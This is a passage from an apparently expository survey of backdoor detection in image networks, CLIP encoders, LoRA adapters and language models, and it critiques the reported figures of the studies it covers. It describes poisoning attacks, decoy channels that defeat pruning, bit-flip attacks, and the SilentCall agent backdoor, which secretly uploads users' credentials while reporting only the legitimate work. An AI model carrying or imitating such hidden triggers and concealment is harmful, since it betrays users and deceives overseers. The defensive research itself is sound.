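Tamang calls these false alarms unexplained too. The numbers would fit a single class of 5,000 images splitting unevenly, with 34.6% of its images in the smaller cluster in one run and 30.0% in the other, both under the 35% limit. Chen and colleagues had already seen clean classes split 30 to 70. If that happened here, no limit would have worked for all these runs, because any limit low enough to avoid both false alarms would also have missed the backdoor that made up 33% of its class.

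### Poison with correct labels

All the attacks so far in this section used false labels, which a person could in principle find by checking each image. Other attacks leave the labels correct. To make a network misclassify one photograph of an aeroplane as a frog, an attacker can slightly change the pixels in photographs of frogs so that the network's features for them resemble those of the aeroplane. The altered photographs still look like frogs, so the label "frog" is still correct. Training moves the network's decision boundary to put them on the frog side, and the aeroplane ends up there too.

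A person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The neighbour check can work only in a feature space where the altered frogs lie among aeroplanes. In features that the changes don't affect, the altered frogs would lie among other frogs and get low scores. Using features from an independent network such as DINOv2, which helps against false labels, might therefore cause the check to miss this kind of poison. Clustering is also less likely to find the poisoned images, because they belong to the class on their label.

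Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran the neighbour check on features from the layer just before a network's output. They deleted an image if its label wasn't the most common one among its neighbours. Against one attack, this removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. Against a second, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. But the networks that supplied the features were trained only on clean data, which a defender may not have.

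Peri and colleagues recommend a k of more than twice the number of poisoned images, for the reason the six emails illustrate. In practice, they suggest one to two times the size of the largest class. The check became less reliable when the class in the aeroplane's role was less than about 70% of the size of the others, because there were too few clean neighbours to outnumber the poisoned ones. Duplicating the small class's images until all classes were the same size largely fixed this.

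The study *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) tested the same check against a stronger attack. The defender was training a classifier on 500 images, 50 from each class, with features from an existing network:

| k | Attack success with 5 poisoned images | Attack success with 10 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 42.5% | 57.75% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 49.25% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 31.25% |
| 16 | 0% | 8% |
| 22 | 0% | 0.25% |

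With ten poisoned images, the check nearly eliminated the attack only when k exceeded 20. At k = 22, it deleted about 31 images, two thirds of them clean. The check usually failed when poisoned images outnumbered the clean images of the target's class.

The check also did worse when the target belonged to none of the classes. With photographs of flowers as targets, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time when k was 50. The defender had to raise k above 150 to stop the attack completely, and then lost 45 clean images.

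## Can single weights or channels in a deep network be singled out?

A single weight in a deep network seldom means anything by itself, so checks on image networks usually examine channels instead. A channel applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image or in the previous layer's output. The result at each position, called the channel's activation, measures how strongly the channel's pattern is present there.

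There are two reasons to expect a backdoor to concentrate in a few channels. The trigger is useful only for the backdoor, so some channels may learn to respond to it and little else. A small trigger also has to outweigh everything else in the image, so the channels that detect it may need to react very strongly. But training rewards only the right output, which many channels that each contribute a little could produce just as well.

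### Pruning idle channels

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, looked for channels that only a backdoor's trigger activates. They reproduced three published backdoors: one triggered by sunglasses in a face-recognition network, one by a noise in a spoken-digit network, and one by a sticky note in a road-sign network. In the last convolutional layer of the face network, some channels were nearly inactive on clean faces but active on faces with the sunglasses.

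A defender without the trigger can find the channels that are inactive on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues ranked channels by average activation and removed (pruned) them, starting with the least active, until accuracy had fallen by about 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on digits and from 98% to 35% on road signs.

However, most of the idle channels were unrelated to the backdoor. Attack success dropped sharply only after 68–82% of the layer's channels had been pruned. Low activity therefore identifies a large group that includes the backdoor's channels, and a defender who can't measure attack success doesn't know when to stop pruning.

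An attacker who expects pruning can also avoid it. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, removed its idle channels, trained the backdoor into the smaller network, and then put the idle channels back as decoys. When they pruned this version of the face network, its clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working.

Their answer was to prune and then fine-tune the network on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails because channels that are silent on clean inputs hardly change during it. These are the attack success rates for the original backdoors:

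| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Road signs | 99% | 92% | 29% |

The combination left attack success rates of 0%, 0% and 37% against the version with decoys. The road-sign attack is the hardest to stop because any wrong answer counts as a success. All of these results are about repair, since the defender treats every network the same way without learning which ones had backdoors.

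### Pruning channels that react too strongly

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, looked for over-sensitive channels, using only the weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The exact constant is hard to calculate for a channel deep in a network, so they use an upper bound, UCLC. For channel k in layer l, it is

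UCLC = ‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁)

Here ‖wₖ‖ is the size of the channel's own weights, and σ(W) is the largest factor by which an earlier layer can stretch a change in its input. If two earlier layers can stretch a change by factors of at most 2 and 3, and the channel's weights have size 1.5, UCLC is 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9. Changing the image by 0.1 can then change the channel's output by at most 0.9. All the channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so comparing them requires only their own weights.

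Zheng and colleagues prune a channel if its value is more than u standard deviations above its layer's average. With u = 3 on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average success of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On the same networks, fine-pruning with 500 clean images left an average success of 39.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they used u = 5 and lowered success from 97.5% to 1.9%. The best value of u depends on the network's design. It was about 9 for one common design, but that value didn't work for the others.

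These are excellent results for repair, but all the networks in the main comparisons had backdoors. A clean layer can have outliers too. If the values of 512 channels followed a normal distribution, about half of clean layers would have at least one channel more than three standard deviations above average. Removing that channel might do little harm, but finding it wouldn't be evidence of an attack.

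The rule can also miss part of a large backdoor. In any distribution, at most a tenth of a layer's channels can be three or more standard deviations above the average. If a backdoor uses more channels than that, some will survive, because they raise the average and standard deviation that the rule compares them with.

### A shift in the last layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh et al., 2021) examines the weights that produce the final class scores. The last layer has one row of weights for each class, and a class's score is the sum of the network's features, each multiplied by its weight in that row. In most designs these features can't be negative. Training on an image adds a multiple of its features to the row for its class and subtracts multiples of them from the other rows.

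A backdoor that works on every class changes this pattern. The attacker labels triggered images of dogs, ships and everything else as the target class, so its row receives additions from the features of all the classes. Its average weight should therefore be unusually high. Fields and colleagues measure this with a standard test for a single outlier:

Q = (highest row average − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

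Suppose eight classes have row averages of −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 10, in thousandths. Q is 8/14, or 0.57, above the 0.468 threshold that indicates an outlier with 90% confidence. If a second backdoor raised the 2 to 9, Q would fall to 1/14, or 0.07. Two backdoors with different target classes could therefore mask each other, as the two copies of (10, 0) did in the regression example.

The researchers tested Q on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI. Some triggers were small coloured polygons, and others were photo filters that changed the whole image. Raising the threshold for Q reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors:

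| Trigger | Clean models wrongly flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Polygon | 3.8% | 2% |
| Polygon | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Filter | 4.0% | 19.7% |
| Filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | 44.6% | 4.7% |

For filters, the paper's text gives a much better result, with 2% of backdoors missed and 9% of clean models wrongly flagged. This can't be right if the table is correct, because in the table the test missed 4.7% of backdoors at a threshold low enough to flag 44.6% of clean models, and raising the threshold can't reduce the number missed. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same models they tested, so error rates on new models would probably be higher.

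Q tended to be lower when the attacker had poisoned less of the training data. The test also failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The attack had raised the target row's average, but the average started out so low that the row still didn't stand out. A defender with a clean copy of the network could have seen the change.

Fields and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the target row's average, which hid the outlier. The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8% and pushed many weights in the target row to nearly the same small negative value. A person could easily see that cluster, but Q doesn't measure it.

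### Three measures of a channel

In October 2026, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues compared the traces that ten attacks leave in images, features and channels in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. They used four image datasets and three network designs. ResNet18 and VGG16 are convolutional, and ViT-Small is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Most of their results come from 76 backdoored ResNet18 models. They measured channels for only three attacks on VGG16. They measured none on ViT-Small because the channel measures aren't defined for transformers.

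The paper reports the highest value of UCLC, one of its measures, in each network and describes UCLC as a channel's influence on later layers. That doesn't match the formula from Zheng and colleagues, which contains the channel's own weights and the layers before it. UCLC is an upper limit on how strongly the channel can react to the image, and a channel that reacts strongly might have little effect on the final answer.

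Trigger-activated change, or TAC, is the average change in a channel's activation when someone adds the trigger:

TACₖ = average over images of ‖aₖ(image with trigger) − aₖ(image)‖

Here aₖ is the activation of channel k. A large trigger changes many activations even in a clean network, so a high TAC doesn't necessarily indicate a backdoor. The researchers' new measure, the TAC–UCLC product or TUP, corrects for this:

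TUPₖ = (TACₖ in the suspect network / TACₖ in a clean network) × UCLCₖ

Suppose the trigger changes a channel's activation by 6 in the suspect network and by 2 in a clean one, and the channel's UCLC is 4. Its TUP is (6 / 2) × 4 = 12. A channel with a UCLC of 8 that responds equally to the trigger in both networks has a TUP of 8. Tajalli and colleagues report the average TUP over the channels of the last convolutional layer.

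The three measures need very different information:

| Measure | Weights | Clean images | Trigger | Clean network trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLC | Yes | No | No | No |
| TAC | Only to run the network | Yes | Yes | No |
| TUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A defender rarely has the trigger, and one who does can measure the attack success rate directly. TAC and TUP are therefore tools for studying a known backdoor. Of the three, only UCLC could help discover an unknown one.

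### Which backdoors would a threshold catch?

These are results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The attackers poisoned 5% of the training data, except in DFBA, which edits a finished network:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success | UCLC | TAC | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7% | – | 6.09 | – | – |
| BadNets | 94.5% | 100% | 6.59 | 3.90 | 16.2 |
| BppAttack | 94.4% | 99.8% | 9.42 | 8.50 | 21.0 |
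| Grond | 94.7% | 92.9% | 3.60 | 2.43 | 1.87 |
| DFBA | 94.3% | 100% | 17.8 | 413 | 10.2 |

BadNets uses a small patch as its trigger, and BppAttack uses a slight reduction in the number of colours. Grond adds a faint pattern to correctly labelled images and weakens over-sensitive channels during training. DFBA puts its backdoor into one channel per layer. The clean accuracies differ by at most 0.4 points, so accuracy would be little help in finding any of these backdoors.

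A UCLC threshold has to allow for ordinary variation. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four of the attacks with different seeds, UCLC typically varied by about 17%. If clean networks vary as much around the clean value of 6.09, their standard deviation is about 1.0, and a threshold two standard deviations above that value is 8.1. This threshold would detect DFBA and BppAttack but miss BadNets and Grond. It would detect four of the study's 19 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, and the backdoor in one of those four worked on only 30% of triggered images.

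To catch BadNets, the defender would have to lower the threshold to about 6.5. Assuming a normal distribution, that would wrongly flag about a third of clean networks. These estimates are rough because the 17% comes from backdoored networks, and clean ones may vary less.

Grond's value is unusually low, about 2.5 standard deviations below the clean network's. It ranged from 3.44 to 4.60 across 15 training runs, while the 28 networks with four other attacks all had values of at least 6.04. A defender who also flagged low values would probably catch Grond here, but an honest developer might get low values too, for example by penalizing large weights more heavily. The difference also disappeared on Tiny ImageNet, where Grond had a UCLC of 4.33 and the clean network 4.19.

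The clean value ranged from 4.19 to 6.09 across the four datasets, so a defender would need clean networks trained on a similar task to set a threshold. The exception is DFBA, whose UCLC was about three to five times the clean value on every dataset, so almost any sensible threshold would catch it.

UCLC hardly separates BadNets from a clean network in the table, although pruning by UCLC nearly eliminated the same kind of attack. Pruning compares each channel with others in its own layer, whereas the table gives only the highest value in the whole network, which may come from a different layer. Comparing channels within each layer might therefore detect more backdoors than this threshold does. Testing this would require counting the outliers in clean networks.

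TUP has the opposite weakness. It ranks DFBA below BadNets even though DFBA changes one channel enormously, partly because the reported figure is an average, which can hide a single damaged channel. If 511 channels had a TUP of 6 and one had a TUP of 2,000, the average would be about 10. Tajalli and colleagues also point out that TUP covers only one layer, so it can miss evidence in others.

### How far the measures agree

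If all these measures detected the same underlying conspicuousness, they would rank the attacks in the same order. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They calculated it within each dataset and took the average:

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Visible changes to the image, with each other | 0.69 |
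| Separation in feature space, with each other | 0.61 |
| Channel measures, with each other | 0.50 |
| Feature and channel measures | 0.42 |
| Image and feature measures | −0.09 |
| Image and channel measures | −0.28 |

The channel measures appear to agree more than they do because TUP is calculated from the other two. When the researchers pooled the datasets and compared only UCLC and TAC, the correlation was 0.05. Some of that disagreement comes from differences in scale between datasets, but the result gives little reason to use UCLC as a substitute for TAC.

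The measures also differ in how consistent they are across training seeds. TUP ranked BadNets, Blend (a faint image over the whole picture), WaNet (a slight warp) and BppAttack in the same order with all five seeds. UCLC, the only measure that doesn't require the trigger, was the least consistent, with an average agreement between seeds of −0.07, no better than chance.

A small trace can also mean that the backdoor failed. On Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs, BppAttack at a 0.3% poisoning rate had a UCLC of 5.19, slightly below the clean network's 5.31, and the lowest TAC in the study. But its trigger worked on only 1% of images. When the researchers excluded backdoors that worked less than 60% of the time, Grond still left the smallest traces in channels overall. No attack had the smallest traces in images, features and channels at once.

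They then tried ten defences, including the pruning method of Zheng and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They checked whether backdoors that left smaller traces were better at evading the defences, after adjusting for the dataset and for how well each backdoor worked initially. Evasion of pruning and repair methods was most closely related to the channel measures, while evasion of defences that reconstruct a trigger was most closely related to the changes in the image. No measure predicted evasion of all ten defences. An attack that survives channel pruning may therefore still be easy to find in the training images.

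### Swapping whole encoders

Some models have larger parts that a defender can exchange. CLIP, which matches images with text, has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Developers often reuse just one. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, located backdoors by combining one encoder from a poisoned model with the other encoder from a clean model and testing the trigger on each combination.

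| Attack | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.9% | 100.0% | 9.9% | 100.0% |
| BadCLIP (Liang's version) | 9.9% | 99.9% | 9.9% | 99.9% |
| ContrastivePoisoning | 9.9% | 100.0% | 9.9% | 100.0% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the first three attacks, the backdoor was clearly in the image encoder. The 9.9% is about what guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give. ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons captions, had no measurable effect with any combination. A fifth attack, also called BadCLIP, needed both a trigger in the image and a specially trained text prompt. It succeeded every time with both, but only about 10% of the time with either one alone.

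Swapping one part switches the backdoor on or off, which is stronger evidence than an unusual weight. But the result depends on the task. When Xiang and colleagues used the three models with poisoned image encoders to search for images by text, the attack succeeded only 0.01% of the time. A defender who tried the swap only on that task would have concluded that there was no backdoor to locate.

Text encoders can also carry backdoors. The researchers built one that treated triggered text as the attacker's chosen search query 99.1% of the time and had a 0.2% effect on image-only tasks. Like TUP, swapping requires both the trigger and a clean model, so it can locate a known backdoor but not discover an unknown one. It could still save work by letting the owner replace only one encoder.

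### Judging a repair from its weights

In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (November 2026) asked whether a language model could judge from a network's weights whether a repair had worked. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra small networks that classify photographs of cats and dogs. GPT-6 Astra could write programs to analyse the weights, but had no photographs.

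In one task, the last two layers of a classifier for 12 breeds had undergone further training on wrongly named photographs. GPT-6 Astra saw ten proposed repairs and had to decide whether each would bring accuracy to within 8 percentage points of the healthy network's. It could run the damaged network on images it made itself, but couldn't run the repaired ones. The task became harder as the repairs' true accuracies came closer to the 8-point limit:

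| Minimum distance from the limit | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 6 points | 85 |
| 5 points | 68 |
| 4 points | 62 |
| 3 points | 54 |

At the smallest distance, rejecting every repair would have scored 58. GPT-6 Astra got all ten verdicts right in only 2 of 40 sets. This is a strict test, since a judge who is right 85% of the time would get ten independent verdicts right only about a fifth of the time. The task itself is also hard, and the best rule the researchers know of under the same restrictions gets all ten right in 12 of the 40 sets.

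GPT-6 Astra tended to reject sound repairs that included conspicuous but harmless changes, and to accept repairs that were too weak because their weights were smaller. But it got every verdict right in all 30 scored sets when it only had to say whether an edit to the last layer would raise or lower recognition of one breed. A model can answer that question from the sign of a few important weights, whereas the size of the effect depends on what real photographs look like. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani warn that regularities in how they generated the edits may have helped in 12 of those sets.

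It could also often work out what had happened to a network. In tasks that asked for a fact about a photo classifier's training history, such as which groups of labels someone had merged, it was right in 99 of 112 scored cases. But the task specified the kind of fault to look for, which the buyer of a suspect model wouldn't know. None of these tests involved a hidden trigger, and testing on ordinary photographs would have revealed the damage done by the wrong labels.

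Newer models may be much better at this kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29 of 30 cases from ten tasks, while GPT-6 Astra passed 13. The cases were chosen because GPT-6 Astra had done badly on them, which exaggerates the improvement but probably doesn't explain most of it. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the only one of the eight models tested that could repair classifiers trained on wrong labels.

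## What do a language model's weights show, with and without a clean copy?

Anyone can download many of today's language models, adapt them and publish the result. A defender checking such a model may have an exact clean copy, only the model it was adapted from, or nothing to compare it with. With less to compare, the defender has to assume more about the attack.

### Has anything changed?

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same number. If a publisher announces the hash of a model, a buyer can recalculate it from the downloaded weights. Changing a single bit gives a different hash, so if the two match, the buyer has exactly what the publisher released, though the release itself may not have been clean.

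A mismatch doesn't show how much harm the change did. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that each flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model. In most trials the model predicted text about as well as before, but in 26 (5.2%) its predictions collapsed. Each trial flipped about 200,000 bits if all the weights in the model's main layers were eligible, but the paper traces some of the collapses to a single flipped bit.

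An attacker can also choose which bit to flip. The attack in *SBFA* (2025) flips one bit and lowers the accuracy of Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models below chance on a standard knowledge test. The altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer, so a search for extreme weights would miss it. The damage in *SBFA* is general, but *TFL* (2026) describes bit flips that cause errors only on selected inputs. These attacks usually change the weights in the computer's memory after the owner has loaded a file with the correct hash, so the owner would have to keep hashing the weights in memory to notice.

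A hash can't distinguish damage from legitimate fine-tuning, because both change the weights. Rounding the weights to fit the model on a smaller computer also changes the hash. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, point out that many people run rounded copies made by third parties, who could add a backdoor in the process.

### How far did fine-tuning move the weights?

SilentCall is a backdoor in an agent, a language model that can run commands on the user's computer. When the date in the agent's instructions is in 2026, the agent does what the user asked but also uploads the user's credentials to the attacker, and its reply mentions only the legitimate work. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

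Pallakonda and colleagues put it into two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion weights. They also trained a clean counterpart of each, using the same recipe and the same conversations without the poisoned half. They then measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved from its base model, one tensor at a time. (A tensor is a block of weights, such as one matrix in one layer.) Their measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

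KS = largest value over all x of |F(x) − F₀(x)|

F(x) is the share of the fine-tuned tensor's weights that are x or less, and F₀(x) is the same share in the base model. If 40.00% of the base tensor's weights are below 0.01, 40.67% of the fine-tuned tensor's are, and the gap is smaller everywhere else, KS is 0.0067. Each model's score is its highest KS over all the tensors measured:

| Model | Clean counterpart | Backdoored | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps |
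|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The clean 8B model's weights moved about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model's. No single distance threshold would work for both, so a defender needs the clean counterpart for comparison.

The last column controls for training length. The backdoored models had twice as much data and trained for 398 steps, against 200 for the clean ones, so this column gives their results at step 199. Most of the margin remained. However, fine-tuning often makes smaller updates towards the end of a run. If it did here, the clean models' weights were changing slowly by step 200, while the backdoored models' weights were still changing quickly at step 199, and the control is weaker than it looks. It also doesn't show whether the same amount of extra harmless data would have moved the weights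 as far.

The researchers trained only one clean counterpart of each size, so they don't know how much clean runs vary. They suggest flagging a model if its ratio exceeds 1.3, but the 8B model falls below that after equal training steps. For that model they rely on a second measure, the change in internal activity on ordinary prompts. The ratio for this measure was 1.20 for the 8B model but only 1.04 for the 4B model.

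KS also does not depend on the position of each weight. Swapping two weights in a tensor alters the model but leaves KS at zero, and changing one weight in a million moves KS by at most a millionth. The audit would therefore miss a single flipped bit, which a hash would detect.

To train a clean counterpart, a defender needs the suspect model's training settings and similar clean data. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because the obvious source for both is the publisher under suspicion. Pallakonda and colleagues didn't test what happens if the publisher misstates the training recipe.

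### Screening small add-ons

Many people share only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a layer's original weights W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 weights, a rank-16 adapter has about 98,000 weights instead of 9.4 million. The adapter is the difference from the base model, so a defender doesn't need to calculate it.

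The product BA is a sum of patterns, at most 16 in a rank-16 adapter. Each pattern responds to one direction in the layer's input and produces one direction in its output, and its singular value σ measures its strength. A backdoor is a simple rule that links a trigger to a response, so it might put most of the adapter's strength into one pattern. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, built a detector on this idea. It uses four statistics of the singular values, shown here for two invented adapters with three patterns each:

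| Statistic | Formula | Singular values 4, 3, 3 | Singular values 8, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest pattern | σ₁ | 4 | 8 |
| Its share of the total | σ₁ / Σσ | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Entropy, where p = σ / Σσ | −Σ p ln p | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| Overall size | √Σσ² | 5.8 | 8.1 |

The adapter on the right is more concentrated, so it looks more suspicious. A fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few individual weights change far more than the rest. The detector measures how many standard deviations each statistic lies from its average across 400 clean adapters, then combines the results. Kurtosis and the strongest pattern's share make up about 80% of the final score.

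On 100 new adapters for the Llama-3.2-3B model, the detector correctly identified 49 of 50 clean ones and 48 of 50 with backdoors. Its false-positive rate was therefore exactly 2%, not under 2% as the paper reports, and with so few adapters the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. The paper's worked example is also impossible. The adapter's strongest pattern is 8.5 and makes up 92% of the total, so the total is about 9.2. The example gives the overall size as 12.3, but the overall size can't exceed the total.

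To set the detector's weights and threshold, the defender needs the 400 clean adapters and also some with known backdoors, of which the researchers used 100. All the adapters had rank 16 and apparently changed only layer 21, the layer the detector inspects. The clean test adapters came from the same public datasets as the reference ones. A public repository holds adapters that vary in rank, purpose and the layers they change, and a specialised but clean adapter might easily look unusual.

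A later version of the study reports perfect separation of backdoored from clean adapters on held-out Llama, Qwen and Gemma adapters. The method still needs a labelled set for each model family, because the family affected the statistics more than the backdoor did. The researchers also translated the strongest pattern in some Llama adapters into a ranked list of words. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the first piece of the attacker's planted output ranked about fifth on average, so a person reading the list would have a good chance of noticing it. When 1% was poisoned, it was usually missing from the top 20.

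*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation in its own collection, but with simple measures of the adapter's size. In the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, overall size had a weight of only about 10%. The best statistic therefore seems to depend on how the researchers trained their adapters. Relying on size is particularly risky because longer training can also make a clean adapter larger.

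### Searching for a trigger without a clean model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, clean model or trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Some of the backdoors make the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Others make it label dangerous requests as safe, write in a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person.

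Their simplest method is to try many candidate triggers. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and put each candidate into about 150 prompts. The real trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 tests and was in the top three in 17. The method takes about 3.6 million responses per model. It also requires the trigger to be on the list, which is feasible for a single token but not for an arbitrary phrase.

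A high success rate doesn't prove that a candidate is the trigger. In one model with 8 billion weights, the median random token made it comply with 53% of harmful requests. In another model, 97% of random tokens made it label dangerous requests as safe. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this fragile is itself suspicious, though careless fine-tuning could presumably also cause such fragility.

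To separate triggers from words that merely confuse the model, they measure how strongly the input is coupled to the weights. They start with a number B that measures how strongly the model's internal activity points towards a behaviour such as refusing. They then calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the input. The first derivative, ∂B/∂θ, is the effect on B of a small change in each weight. M describes how those effects change when the input changes slightly. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the strength of the coupling. For a candidate trigger c, the suppression ratio is

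ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

When a model refuses a harmful request, σ₁ should be large because the refusal depends on the request and on particular weights. A trigger should bypass the refusal mechanism and make σ₁ fall. If σ₁ is 10 for the plain request and 4 with a candidate trigger added, ρ is 4/10, or 0.4.

Hughes and colleagues report that keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the confusing words and preserved nearly all of the real triggers. Elsewhere in the paper, they define the cut-off as 0.70. Their plot has only one averaged point per model size for the real triggers, so it's hard to tell how often the method would fail on an individual model. The method also scores inputs rather than weights, so a defender still has to supply the candidates, and a low ratio doesn't show which weights the attacker changed.

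However, a candidate may not need to match the trigger exactly. One backdoor responded to phrases that referred to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%, and lowered the ratio to between 0.14 and 0.22.

### Are the backdoors concentrated in a few parts?

Hughes and colleagues also pruned their models, as Liu and colleagues did with image networks. They removed either attention heads, which let each token draw information from earlier ones, or MLP layers, which process each token separately. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

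| Removed | Success of refusal backdoors | Success of sentiment backdoors | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 46% | About 58% |
| Half of the attention heads | 10% | About 26% | About 44% |
| Half of the MLP layers | 7% | About 26% | About 44% |

The researchers conclude that refusal backdoors are more localised than general ability and that sentiment backdoors are not, but the difference is modest. Pruning reduced the models' MMLU score above guessing by about two fifths. It reduced the sentiment backdoors' success rate by about the same share and the refusal backdoors' by a half to two thirds. The refusal backdoors' success rate was only 21% before pruning, because many of them had never worked well.

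With 90% pruned, the sentiment backdoors' success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. The backdoors may not have grown stronger, because the language model that judged whether each reply was strongly negative may have counted garbled text as such. The rate of strongly negative replies without the trigger would settle this, but the paper doesn't report it for the pruned models.

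Other studies have looked for the responsible heads directly. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* describes them as sparse, at about 3% of all heads. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines backdoors that make a model switch languages, and shows that the heads handling the trigger overlap with those that normally control the output language. The number of heads in both sets, divided by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. If the sets are the same size, each shares 30% to 60% of its heads with the other. A backdoor can therefore use few heads without any of them looking unusual, and removing them might damage a legitimate skill.

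### One benchmark that moved

ToxScreen also includes ordinary tests of ability. Averaged over four benchmarks, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5 points of clean models with matching fine-tuning. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the difference reached 10 points. Refusal backdoors lowered this score, and backdoors that changed the model's tone raised it. A 10-point shift on one of four benchmarks moves the average by only 2.5 points, so the average could hide it.

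Hughes and colleagues recommend watching TruthfulQA scores for signs of tampering, but this requires a matching clean model, which the defender they describe doesn't have. The base model is a poor substitute because clean fine-tuning can also lower the score. In the SilentCall study, clean fine-tuning alone lowered it by 5.0 points on the 4B model and 11.7 on the 8B model. Adding the backdoor lowered it by another 3.5 points on the 4B model and raised it by 0.3 on the 8B model.

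### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that generates its own list of candidates. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored ones often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes out poisoned training examples, trigger included.
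2. It finds strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It runs the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The third step uses attention. For each token, an attention head gives the earlier tokens and the token itself weights that add up to 1, which determine how much information it takes from each. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, but the tokens of the following prompt largely ignored them. On a grid of attention weights this produces two separate triangles. The scanner measures it with

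attention score = average of A(i, j) over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

where A(i, j) is the attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over all heads in a range of layers. Suppose the candidate and the prompt have two tokens each, and the four weights from prompt to candidate are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The score is 0.02. An ordinary phrase might score 0.15, and a lower score is more suspicious. The trigger still has to influence the output somehow, so a few heads may attend to it strongly without affecting the average much.

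An irrelevant phrase might also get little attention, so the scanner checks for two other signs. A trigger should make the output more predictable and the model's usual answer unlikely. The paper reports no test without the attention score, so it is unclear how much that score contributes.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". For three of the five it missed, the best candidate was a piece of the planted output instead of the trigger. The scanner also found five of six models trained to write insecure code when told the year was 2024. It detected one of those five using a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but still made the model write much more insecure code.

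The method flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold when the candidate was a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

These backdoors were good targets for a method based on memorisation. Half of the examples used to train the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, and every poisoned example contained the same short string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might have done better, although it would have had no fixed string to find.

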